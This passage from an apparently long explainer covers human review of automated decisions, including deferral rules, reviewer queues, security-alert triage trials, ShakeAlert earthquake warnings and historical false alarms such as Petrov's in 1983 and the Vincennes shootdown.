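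The model does better than guessing, but it can't yet give an early warning, because it used totals for the whole run, when the outcome had already happened. In the third fault, failure meant that the reactor had set off its highest temperature alarm, which added to the number of alarms. Operators would need a prediction based on the first few minutes, while they could still step in.

The two statistical models also disagree about which support worked best in the alarm flood.

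| Support | Chance of success: Bayesian network | Chance of success: logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 31% |
| Filtered alarms | 52% | 38% |
| Filtered alarms and on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| All of these and AI advice | 31% | 45% |

The logistic regression appears to treat the type of support as a number from 1 to 4, which pushes its estimates towards a steady rise or fall from group to group. It would therefore have had trouble showing that the second group did best. The direct comparisons don't show this either, because the three groups with support didn't differ significantly in how often they failed. The AI system never gave deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show what these operators would have done if it had.

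### Remedies and their costs

Practice without the automation is one of the better-supported ways to help people notice its failures. In a laboratory flying task in 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people back manual control for ten minutes midway through a session, and they then noticed more of the automation's failures. Experiencing failures in training also helps. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues let some trainees see a diagnostic aid make mistakes, and those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, though some still followed a wrong diagnosis.

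When people practice by doing the work without automation, they do it less well than the automated system would. In the heart study, technicians missed about 41 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients than the network did. If a clinic turned the network off for one patient in 20 to keep its technicians in practice, it would miss roughly two more diagnoses per 1,000 patients. Practicing on stored recordings with known answers avoids that harm and lets the clinic tell people how they did, which was one of the things that kept Mackworth's participants alert. But the clinic still has to pay for the practice time, and people may behave differently when they know it's an exercise.

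Displays that show the evidence can make a failure easier to see. A presentation hosted by NASA recommends such transparency to reduce the problems that come with more automation. In a driving simulator in 2007, Bobbie Seppelt and John Lee tested a display that continuously showed drivers how the car's automatic cruise control was behaving in relation to its limits. Drivers with the display braked sooner and more consistently when the situation exceeded those limits. Onnasch and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared the displays used in their 18 experiments, though they had too few experiments to rule one out.

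These displays take up screen space and time to read, both scarce during an alarm flood. They also have to show something that can reveal the error, such as the clean heart trace that the bedside screens in San Francisco often left out.

A third approach is to have the person judge first and see the machine's answer afterwards. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose ingredient substitutions with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than a design that showed the recommendation with an explanation. People still followed some wrong advice, and they tended to dislike the designs that helped most.

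Judging first also gives up most of the time that automation saves, because the person has to work through the case without the machine's help. A physician could do this for a few heart recordings a day, but not for two weeks of heartbeats from every patient. Operators at a plant with thousands of sensors could do it only for a small share of cases, and would need some way to choose them.

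## Sending only the uncertain cases to a person

One way to choose the cases, called deferral, is to let the machine decide those it is confident about and pass the rest to a person. This is worth doing only if the two together do better than the machine alone, and the evidence on that is less encouraging than one might expect.

### How well people and AI do together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. To compare experiments with different scales, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

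$$g = \frac{\text{average score of the pair} - \text{average score of the better one alone}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

The average was −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the pairs did somewhat worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. They still did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options (−0.27), as an operator does when deciding whether an alarm is real. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair did better than either alone when the person was better (0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant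 difference.

Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular control room. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the pairs, because the researchers used the same results to decide whether the person or the AI was better. Where the two were about equally good, the pair was compared with whichever had been luckier.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots. This time AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. By October 26, 2026, the analysis covered 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 54 of the experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, or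 by 0.20 without the outliers.

Human-AI pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this result as tentative and worth further study, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The results also may not apply to networks such as PhaseNet, which aren't generative AI.

### What a pair needs in order to gain

A person who sees a machine's answer and has the last word changes the result only by overruling the machine. If *r* is the share of cases in which the person replaces a wrong answer with the right one, and *w* is the share in which they replace a right answer with a wrong one, then

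$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = \text{accuracy of the machine} + r - w$$

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same setup for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes the person and the AI made their errors independently and that whoever was right always decided.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | Together, if the right one always decided |
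|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

Correct overrulings outnumbered harmful ones by 17 per 100 bird pictures, but harmful ones outnumbered correct ones by 4 per 100 hotel reviews.

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only if they make different errors, since neither can correct a case that both get wrong. The final decision on each case also has to go to whichever of them is right. The hotel reviews probably met the first condition reasonably well but not the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it.

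In more than 95 percent of the setups reviewed, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

A program can also limit a person's options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game about fighting a spreading wildfire. An AI agent scored each burning square on the map, and players could choose only from squares that scored close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting that left every square open to one that left only the highest-scoring square.

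People who played with this help did about 30 percent better than people without it, and slightly more than 2 percent better than the agent alone. This is encouraging because the agent was much better than unaided people, and in such cases a person and an agent together usually do worse than the agent alone. But this was a game, and a company would have to ask whether a 2 percent gain would pay for the person.

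### The deferral rule

Deferral settles in advance who decides each case. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the basic rule to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow, who published a fuller analysis in 1970. Chow considered a program that could leave a case unclassified for a fixed penalty. The program should do so whenever the expected penalty for its own error is higher.

If a person takes over the refused cases, the cost of refusing has two parts, because the review takes time and the person is sometimes wrong. Let an error cost 1 unit. If *c* is the machine's probability of being right, *k* is the cost of a review and *h* is the person's error rate, the machine should defer when

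$$1 - c > k + h$$

Suppose that the person is wrong 5 percent of the time and that a review adds a loss of 0.02, one fiftieth of the loss from an error. The right side is then 0.07, so the machine should defer whenever its confidence is below 93 percent. At 90 percent confidence, the expected loss is 0.10 if the machine decides alone and 0.07 if it asks. At 95 percent, the machine is as accurate as the person, so asking would only add the 0.02 for the review.

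For a yes-or-no question, the rule gives two probability limits, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains. With these costs, the machine reports an event if the probability is above 93 percent, reports no event if it is below 7 percent, and otherwise sends the case to a person.

The limits move if one kind of error costs more than the other. Take the pump from the first section, where a stop costs $10,000 and a breakdown $200,000. Let *p* be the probability that the pump is about to break down. Leaving it running has an expected cost of $200,000*p*, and stopping it costs $10,000. An engineer can check the pump for $200 but wrongly stops 5 percent of healthy pumps and wrongly clears 5 percent of faulty ones. The expected cost of asking the engineer is

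$$200 + (1-p)(0.05 \times 10{,}000) + p\,(0.95 \times 10{,}000 + 0.05 \times 200{,}000) = 700 + 19{,}000\,p$$

Asking an engineer is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.4 and 49 percent. Above 49 percent, the machine should stop the pump without asking, because an engineer who clears one faulty pump in 20 would cost the plant more in breakdowns than they would save by preventing unnecessary stops.

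### When the machine's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the machine's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a network reports 97 percent confidence on each of 1,000 cases but is right on only 85 percent of them. The rule sends none of these cases to a person, and the network makes 150 errors. A person reviewing all 1,000 would have made 50 errors, and the burden of the reviews would have been equivalent to another 20, for a total of 70. The rule therefore more than doubles the combined burden of errors and review.

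Underconfidence is less dangerous but still wasteful. If the network reports 90 percent confidence but is right 98 percent of the time, it defers all 1,000 cases. The total cost is then 70 instead of 20, and the reviewer spends time that other cases may need.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class, which helps if a network's probabilities are too high for earthquakes but not for explosions. The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. If the threshold is 80 percent, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88 or 96 percent, so engineers can concentrate on checking the scores near the threshold.

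*Classification with Reject Option* divides difficult cases into ambiguous ones, where the signal fits more than one class, and novel ones, where the training data contained little or nothing similar. Low confidence can reveal an ambiguous case, but may not reveal a novel one. A system that defers only low-confidence cases could therefore fail to send a novel case to the person best able to recognise it as strange.

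Engineers can add a separate test for unfamiliar signals. They can also have someone review a random sample of the cases that the machine classified with high confidence, preferably without seeing its answers. If 1 percent of those answers are wrong, a careful reviewer who checks 300 of them has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

### Learning to defer

The rule above uses a single error rate for the person, but people find some cases much harder than others, and cases that confuse the machine may well confuse people too. If the person in the first example is wrong on 15 percent of the cases sent to them, the threshold should be 83 percent, not 93.

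Suppose a network is 80 percent sure that one signal came from a mine blast and 80 percent sure that another came from a distant earthquake. The analyst correctly identifies 98 percent of such blasts but only 75 percent of such earthquakes. With the same review cost as before, deferring the blast costs 0.04 and deferring the earthquake costs 0.27, while the network's expected cost is 0.20 for either. The network should therefore defer the blast and keep the earthquake. No confidence threshold could separate them, because the network is equally confident about both.

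David Madras and colleagues introduced a method called learning to defer in 2018. It trains the machine on the person's record as well as on the correct answers. For each training case *i*, let $M_i$ be 1 if the machine is wrong and 0 if it is right, let $H_i$ be the same for the person, and let $d_i$ be 1 if the machine defers. The aim is to make the total cost as small as possible:

$$\sum_i \left[(1-d_i)\,M_i + d_i\,(H_i + k)\right]$$

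The machine can therefore afford to do badly on cases that the person handles well, and training can concentrate on the rest.

A training procedure can't minimise this sum directly, because an answer is either right or wrong and a small change in the weights usually changes neither. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed a smooth substitute. They added "defer" to the network's list of possible answers, so that it competes for a share of the score with the real classes. Leaving out the review cost, the error for one training case is

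$$E = -\ln p_{\text{correct class}} - (1-H)\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

The second term counts only if the person got the case right. Training therefore raises the "defer" score for signals like those people have judged correctly. Mozannar and Sontag proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this training makes the system defer exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the machine.

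The method needs many cases with both the person's answer and the correct answer from another source, and such data are rare. In the nuclear-test-ban network, analysts' decisions serve as the correct answers, so they can't be used to measure analysts' errors. The study of DeepRhythmAI collected suitable data, but this took 17 panels of experts. A plant whose pumps seldom fail has almost no examples of failure to use, and one engineer's record may not reliably predict how another will perform.

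Much of the research since then has relaxed these requirements. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with a changing group of experts. In a test on everyday images that people had labelled, its method was more accurate than a simple rule that deferred below 50 percent confidence and picked an expert at random. The method sent more cases to the better experts, so the test doesn't show how much more accurate it would be than a rule that also chose experts sensibly. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose accuracy changes over time, and other recent work covers fatigue, missing answers and experts new to the system.

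### What selection does to the reviewer

Most of these methods assume that a person's accuracy doesn't depend on which other cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. It first showed that three common deferral methods send people a skewed selection of cases. On chest X-rays, where 3 percent of the training images belonged to the rare class, the methods deferred about 10 percent of all images but 38 to 48 percent of the rare ones.

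In an online experiment, 226 people classified 150 pictures of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some people saw equal numbers of each kind, and others saw a set that was 90 percent one kind. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62 percent of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72 percent for people who saw an even mix. People who saw mostly galaxies that were not smooth were also less accurate on those than people who saw an even mix.

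This is the opposite of what happens in long watches, where people tend to miss the rare signal. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. They were wrong more often when they switched answers. The participants weren't specialists, and nobody told them what mix to expect or whether their answers were right. An experienced analyst might not be misled so easily. But the result suggests that engineers should measure a person's error rate on the cases that person will actually receive, and tell that person roughly what share are likely to be real events.

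### The reviewer's queue

A reviewer also has limited time. Suppose that one person handles 20 cases an hour. If μ is the number they can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision is

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

in hours, and the average number of cases waiting or under review is λ times *W*.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average time to clear a case | Average number waiting or under review |
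|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 16 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 1 hour | 19 |
| More than 20 | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

At 19 cases an hour, the reviewer has time for all of them, but the average case still waits 57 minutes for a three-minute review. This is because cases arrive irregularly, and the reviewer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet.

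The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, and that a single reviewer takes cases in order and never tires. The 57-minute wait would be about half as long if every review took exactly three minutes, and longer if the reviewer tired.

Companies that review online posts have faced this problem on a large scale. *QUEST* (2021) describes how Facebook simulated its human reviewers as a call centre, with doubtful posts in place of callers. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) includes the queue in the deferral rule, so the decision to send a post for review depends on the delay as well as the risk of a wrong decision. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses the same problem for language models that pass questions to busy experts.

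In the table, going from 18 to 19 cases an hour adds ten cases to the average backlog. If each hour a case waits does a tenth as much harm as an error, then each extra case sent does as much harm as one error, mostly by delaying other cases. A machine that accounted for this would decide the extra case itself, even if it were little better than guessing. The best threshold therefore depends on how busy the reviewer is, and a fixed limit of 93 percent will send too many cases when the reviewer is busiest.

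### When the cases arrive together

The assumption that cases arrive independently is the least realistic one for sensor networks. One storm, power failure or large earthquake can affect hundreds of sensors at once and make the machine's output uncertain for all of them.

Suppose that a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour normally receives 16, and a storm adds 60 at once. The backlog shrinks by only four cases an hour, so clearing it takes about 15 hours. A second reviewer would cut this to two and a half hours but would have little to do on an ordinary day. A company that plans its staffing from the daily average will probably not hire a second reviewer.

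Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A power cut affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. During a power outage, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. The outage caused what the company calls a "concentrated spike" in requests, and a backlog built up. Some responses came late, which added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo paused the service in the area and told its cars to pull over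 and park.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the power outage caused a large number of them at once. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In effect, this tells the whole fleet about an outage once, much as alarm software groups the alarms caused by a single fault.

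The company didn't publish how many requests there were, how many staff answered them or how long the delays lasted, so outsiders can't work out how much of the disruption came from the queue. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free one before they could move the next. In the simple formula, a long queue doesn't make each case harder to handle, but here it may have.

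### Security alerts without analysts

Analysts at companies that monitor computer networks for break-ins triage alerts every day, closing harmless ones and passing suspicious ones on for investigation. Several recent studies of AI for triage tested only software or calculated what an analyst might do.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, simulated analysts with fixed rules. One acted only when the machine's uncorrected confidence reached 70 percent. Another used corrected probabilities and acted at about 9 percent, because a missed attack was counted as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The first missed far more attacks, as one would expect from its much higher threshold. Chowdhury and Tanvir had designed a test on people but had not yet run it.

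*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) calculates what happens when an analyst who recognises 90 percent of attacks reviews every alert instead of about an eighth of them. False alarms that lead to action fall from 12.6 to 0.7 percent, but the share of attacks detected also falls, from 97.1 to 88.5 percent, because the analyst dismisses some real attacks.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave language models 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack and let them search the surrounding logs. The models missed at least 40 percent of the attack alerts under each of five common ways of organising them. They often closed an alert because a search had returned nothing, although they may only have searched in the wrong place.

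The researchers then built a system in which one model proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them, with stricter demands for evidence before closing an alert. It missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and set aside 18.4 percent of all alerts for analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 percent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Nobody could have known that in advance, but it made the test easier than its size suggests. No analysts took part, so the test doesn't show what they would have done with the alerts set aside for them.

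### Security alerts with analysts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested professional analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the AI agent in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money).

The 167 analysts each judged 25 real emails, five of them malicious. One group worked without AI. A second group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. A third group saw the emails in the same order but wasn't told about the agent. The agent had made no errors on the original emails, so Bono changed some of its verdicts. Each queue contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email it had supposedly flagged.

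| What the analysts did | With the agent's verdicts | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised malicious emails that the agent had flagged | 88% | 82% |
| Recognised harmless emails that the agent had cleared | 86% | 65% |
| Missed the malicious email that the agent had cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Wrongly condemned the harmless email that the agent had flagged | 54% | 48% |

The second and third differences were statistically significant. The analysts relied on the agent mainly when it classified an email as harmless, which made them better at recognising harmless emails and much worse at catching malicious emails the agent had missed. These professionals showed automation bias even though Bono had told them that about 5 percent of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong.

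The trial's best-known figure is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure from the measurements. In normal use, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts see only the rest. No group in the trial worked this way, so Bono combined the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others. The calculation assumed that 12 percent of emails were malicious and that the agent made no errors. If 20 percent are malicious and the agent misses one in five of them, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83 percent of the gain came from not showing analysts the emails the agent had closed.

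Bono concludes that having people review what the agent has cleared brings little benefit, because they mostly agree with it. The trial's figures give some reason to doubt this, since analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still caught 54 percent of its planted misses. If the agent misses one malicious email in five, analysts who review only the flagged emails find about 70 percent of all malicious ones, and analysts who review everything find about 81 percent. For every 50 emails, reviewing everything means reading 40 more to find about one more malicious email, and wrongly judging four to six harmless ones to be malicious. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a successful attack would do.

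Hiding the agent's verdicts from analysts would make their second look more independent. Analysts without AI missed only 17 percent of the emails that the agent had supposedly cleared by mistake, but they also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the harmless ones.

A trial of 25 emails is too short to show how analysts behave once they are used to such a system. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied a university's security centre for 14 months and let its analysts use an AI assistant on real alerts for the last four months. The assistant gathered evidence and drafted a report, and the analysts made the decision. They reused its output in more than 90 percent of the cases where they consulted it, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 percent of their time. But the estimate relies on the analysts' own reports of how long the work took by hand,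 and the study had no comparison group. The high rate of reuse could mean that the drafts were good, that the analysts had stopped checking them closely, or both.

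## Decisions that must be made in seconds

A human check is worth having only if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay. An analyst can usually spend a minute on a suspicious email without making anything worse, but a gas leak does more damage with every second someone spends checking the alarm.

### When the answer flips

Suppose that a detector at a chemical plant can close a gas valve by itself. Half of its alarms are real. An unnecessary shutdown costs $40,000. An operator needs 60 seconds to check an alarm, recognises 90 percent of the false ones and never dismisses a real one. On average, the check saves

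$$0.5 \times 0.9 \times \$40{,}000 = \$18{,}000$$

per alarm. If a real leak does *d* dollars of damage per second, the delay costs 0.5 × 60 × *d*, or 30*d*.

| Damage per second of leak | Saved by avoiding false shutdowns | Cost of the delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $18,000 | $3,000 | Ask the operator |
| $500 | $18,000 | $15,000 | Ask the operator |
| $2,000 | $18,000 | $60,000 | Close the valve at once |

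Having an operator check each alarm stops being worthwhile when delay during a leak costs more than $600 a second. If the operator also dismisses 2 percent of real leaks, and each dismissal costs $1 million, those mistakes add an average of $10,000 per alarm and lower the break-even point to about $270 a second.

A quicker check costs less but probably catches fewer errors. At $2,000 a second, a ten-second check saves money only if the operator recognises more than half of the false alarms in that time.

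The harm from delay can increase suddenly rather than steadily. A warning that arrives after the danger is almost useless, however accurate it is.

### From the first waves to a phone alert

ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with universities and state agencies, warns people in California, Oregon and Washington that an earthquake has begun and shaking is coming. It is fully automatic. The S waves that do most of an earthquake's damage travel more slowly than its P waves, which do little. Data travel faster than either, so a station near where the earthquake starts can provide a warning for people farther away.

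According to ShakeAlert's description of its algorithms, a program called EPIC looks for P waves and reports an earthquake when at least four stations, and 40 percent of the stations nearby, have detected them. It estimates the magnitude from half a second to about four seconds of data per station. A second program, FinDer, compares the pattern of strong shaking with stored patterns to estimate the length of fault that is breaking. For earthquakes of magnitude 7 and above, a third program uses satellite positioning to measure how far the ground has moved.

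The system then combines these estimates, giving more weight to EPIC for smaller earthquakes and to FinDer for larger ones. It predicts how strongly each area will shake and publishes a message if the magnitude and the predicted shaking exceed set limits. Phone companies, apps and railways pass the message on or act on it, for example by slowing trains.

Where seismic stations are dense, the first alert typically comes 4 to 6 seconds after the earthquake begins (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025, *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes*). Many phones receive it 0.5 to 5 seconds later. People then need 5 to 15 seconds to drop to the ground, take cover and hold on.

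If an alert reaches phones eight seconds after an earthquake starts and S waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, the waves have already covered about 28 kilometres, and everyone within that distance gets the alert too late. Someone 50 kilometres away has about six seconds of warning. If a seismologist took ten seconds to approve the alert, the waves would cover about 63 kilometres before it arrived. The area without a warning would be about five times as large and would include the places where the shaking is usually strongest.

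According to USGS's 2018 plan for the system, no person approves alerts because they are active too briefly for a reviewer to cancel them. A reviewer can only send a retraction afterwards. People still choose the thresholds and test new software on recordings of past earthquakes, and after an event they review messages for any earthquake estimated at magnitude 4 or above.

### Timely, missed and false alerts

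ShakeAlert detects earthquakes reliably inside its network. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that 94 of the 95 events that the system put at magnitude 4.5 or higher between October 2019 and September 2023 were real earthquakes. The system labelled seven events "false" because no catalogued earthquake matched them in time and place, but six of these were real earthquakes that it had located badly. It located three other earthquakes so badly that they counted as missed, and it produced nothing for four more.

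*CEEWS*, a presentation by Marty from the Berkeley Seismology Lab, reports similar results for California up to August 2024, with 106 true alerts, 3 false and 8 missed, which gives a positive predictive value of 97 percent and a sensitivity of 93 percent. Cal OES's *California Earthquake Early Warning Business Plan Update* (2026) attributes about 70 percent of false and missed alerts to one area at the edge of the network, off northern California, where there are few sensors on the ocean side.

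These figures are far better than those for the heart monitors in San Francisco, but they measure only detection, and a correct alert can still come too late. The table shows how much warning people had, or could have had, before strong shaking in four larger earthquakes. Intensity measures shaking at a particular place. Shaking of intensity 6 is strong enough to cause some damage, and 8 is severe.

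| Earthquake | Magnitude | Warning before strong shaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ridgecrest, July 2019 | 6.4 | No significant warning at intensity 6 or above |
| Ridgecrest, July 2019 | 7.1 | Roughly 5–10 seconds at 25–30 percent of places with intensity 6; none at 7 or above |
| Ferndale, December 2022 | 6.4 | 0–23 seconds at intensity 6; 0–12 seconds at intensity 8 |
| Off Cape Mendocino, December 2024 | 7.0 | At most 5–55 seconds at intensity 6 or above |

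McGuire and colleagues report the first three results. At Ridgecrest, data arrived late, but the estimated magnitude couldn't have reached 7.1 even with perfect data links, because the software gave too much weight to EPIC's early estimates. The developers spent several years correcting this. The Cape Mendocino result comes from *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The earthquake began offshore. The first estimate took 15 seconds and put the magnitude at only 5.6, but the system still delivered about five million alerts. A false trigger at one station happened to keep the estimated location accurate.

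Waiting for certainty would shorten the warnings further. In one example from Route Fifty's *The Limits of Earthquake Early-Warning Alerts* (2018), San Francisco would have only eight seconds of warning if the system waited until it expected very strong shaking there. The alert thresholds are therefore low. In June 2026, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Mendocino County set off alerts for more than a million people, and many of those in the Bay Area felt very little, according to CBS News' *Northern California 5.6 magnitude earthquake prompts ShakeAlerts for over 1 million people* (2026). The system worked as designed, because the MyShake app alerts even people who can expect only weak shaking.

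### Checks that need no person

ShakeAlert relies mainly on agreement between stations to reject false signals. A passing lorry may shake one seismometer but rarely shakes four at once. FinDer also requires the stations it uses to be neighbours. At some sites, the software can compare two kinds of sensor to catch electronic noise in one of them. Another check rejects waves from large, distant earthquakes.

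When any one of several detection programs can raise an alarm, each adds its own errors rather than checking the others. An early version of ShakeAlert ran several similar programs because its developers expected this to make it more robust. Instead, it produced more false alerts, and they merged the programs into one.

ShakeAlert can also delay alerts to places where a delay does little harm. For the first five seconds after issuing an alert, it sends it no farther than 100 kilometres from the earthquake, which gives the software time to improve its estimate before alerting people farther away. In May 2023, the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was magnitude 6.4, but five seconds later it was 5.5. The delay prevented unnecessary emergency alerts in Sacramento.

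A private warning network in Sichuan, China, made a much larger error on August 24, 2026, when it issued an alert for a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the shaking began. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the estimate fell to 6.4 a second later and to 3.7 a second after that. Waiting those two seconds would have prevented the panic, but the estimate would have been too low, since China's national network put the earthquake at 4.7.

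Agreement between stations is strong evidence only if they fail independently. If each of four independent stations has a one in 1,000 chance of a false trigger during a given minute, the probability that all four trigger falsely together is one in a trillion. But if a faulty data link has the same chance of triggering three of them at once, only one more false trigger is needed, and the probability rises to one in a million.

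On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that the software misinterpreted data from five stations. Three sent false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. The fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. USGS acknowledges that its safeguards were insufficient and is changing how the software handles false triggers.

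People as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts to take cover, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025). USGS removed the earthquake from its website moments later, so its staff or other software had recognised the error, but the alerts had already gone out. Angie Lux, a scientist on the project, told Graff that this was the system's first mistaken warning since 2019. The one earlier event without a real earthquake presumably never became a public alert.

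The Nevada alert is weak evidence for requiring human approval. A seismologist would probably have seen that the readings were wrong, but having one check every alert would use up most of the useful warning time in real earthquakes. A false alert also does fairly little harm, since people take cover and then get up again. USGS cites research from 1990 that found the public accepts false alerts if someone explains them. McGuire and colleagues are more cautious, saying the effects of sending too many earthquake alerts aren't yet well understood.

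### Warnings of a nuclear attack

Acting on a false warning of a nuclear attack could kill millions of people, so even a few minutes of checking can be very valuable. On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

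In later interviews, Petrov said he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed no missiles. He still wasn't sure the alarm was false, and years later he put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

Petrov's judgement is good evidence that a person can use knowledge that a machine lacks. The warning software could not assess whether five missiles made sense as a first strike. But the Soviet Union never published an inquiry, so the story comes mainly from his own account and the recollections of a general who commanded the warning forces. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles. His superiors would have had to decide, and nobody knows what they would have done if he had reported an attack.

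One correct decision also doesn't show how reliable such officers are. If the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in 100,000 and the chance of a false warning is one in 1,000, a warning is about 100 times more likely to be false than real. An officer who dismissed every warning would have been right that night too, but would also have dismissed a real attack.

The United States had similar false warnings. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (1981), a review by the US General Accounting Office, examined errors at the command centre that watches for attacks on North America. In November 1979, data from a simulated attack appeared on the live displays. In June 1980, a faulty computer component produced false counts of incoming missiles. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. They could correct the displays because they had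 this second source of evidence and a few minutes to use it.

### USS Vincennes

Five years after Petrov's decision, a US Navy crew misinterpreted largely correct data. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending to attack.

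The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the data from the ship's Aegis combat system. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial route and sending a civilian identification code. But one operator had reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still pointed at the airport the flight had left and had picked up a military aircraft there. Others then reported that the approaching aircraft was descending. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first learning of the aircraft as a possible threat.

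The investigators thought stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part. In terms of data/frame theory, the crew had a frame ("an F-14 is attacking us") and fitted new readings to it. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat, so the available data did not make the wrong conclusion inevitable.

The display made the error easier to make. Operators saw the altitude as a number on a small screen and had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. A simple program could have compared them and shown the word "climbing" beside the track.

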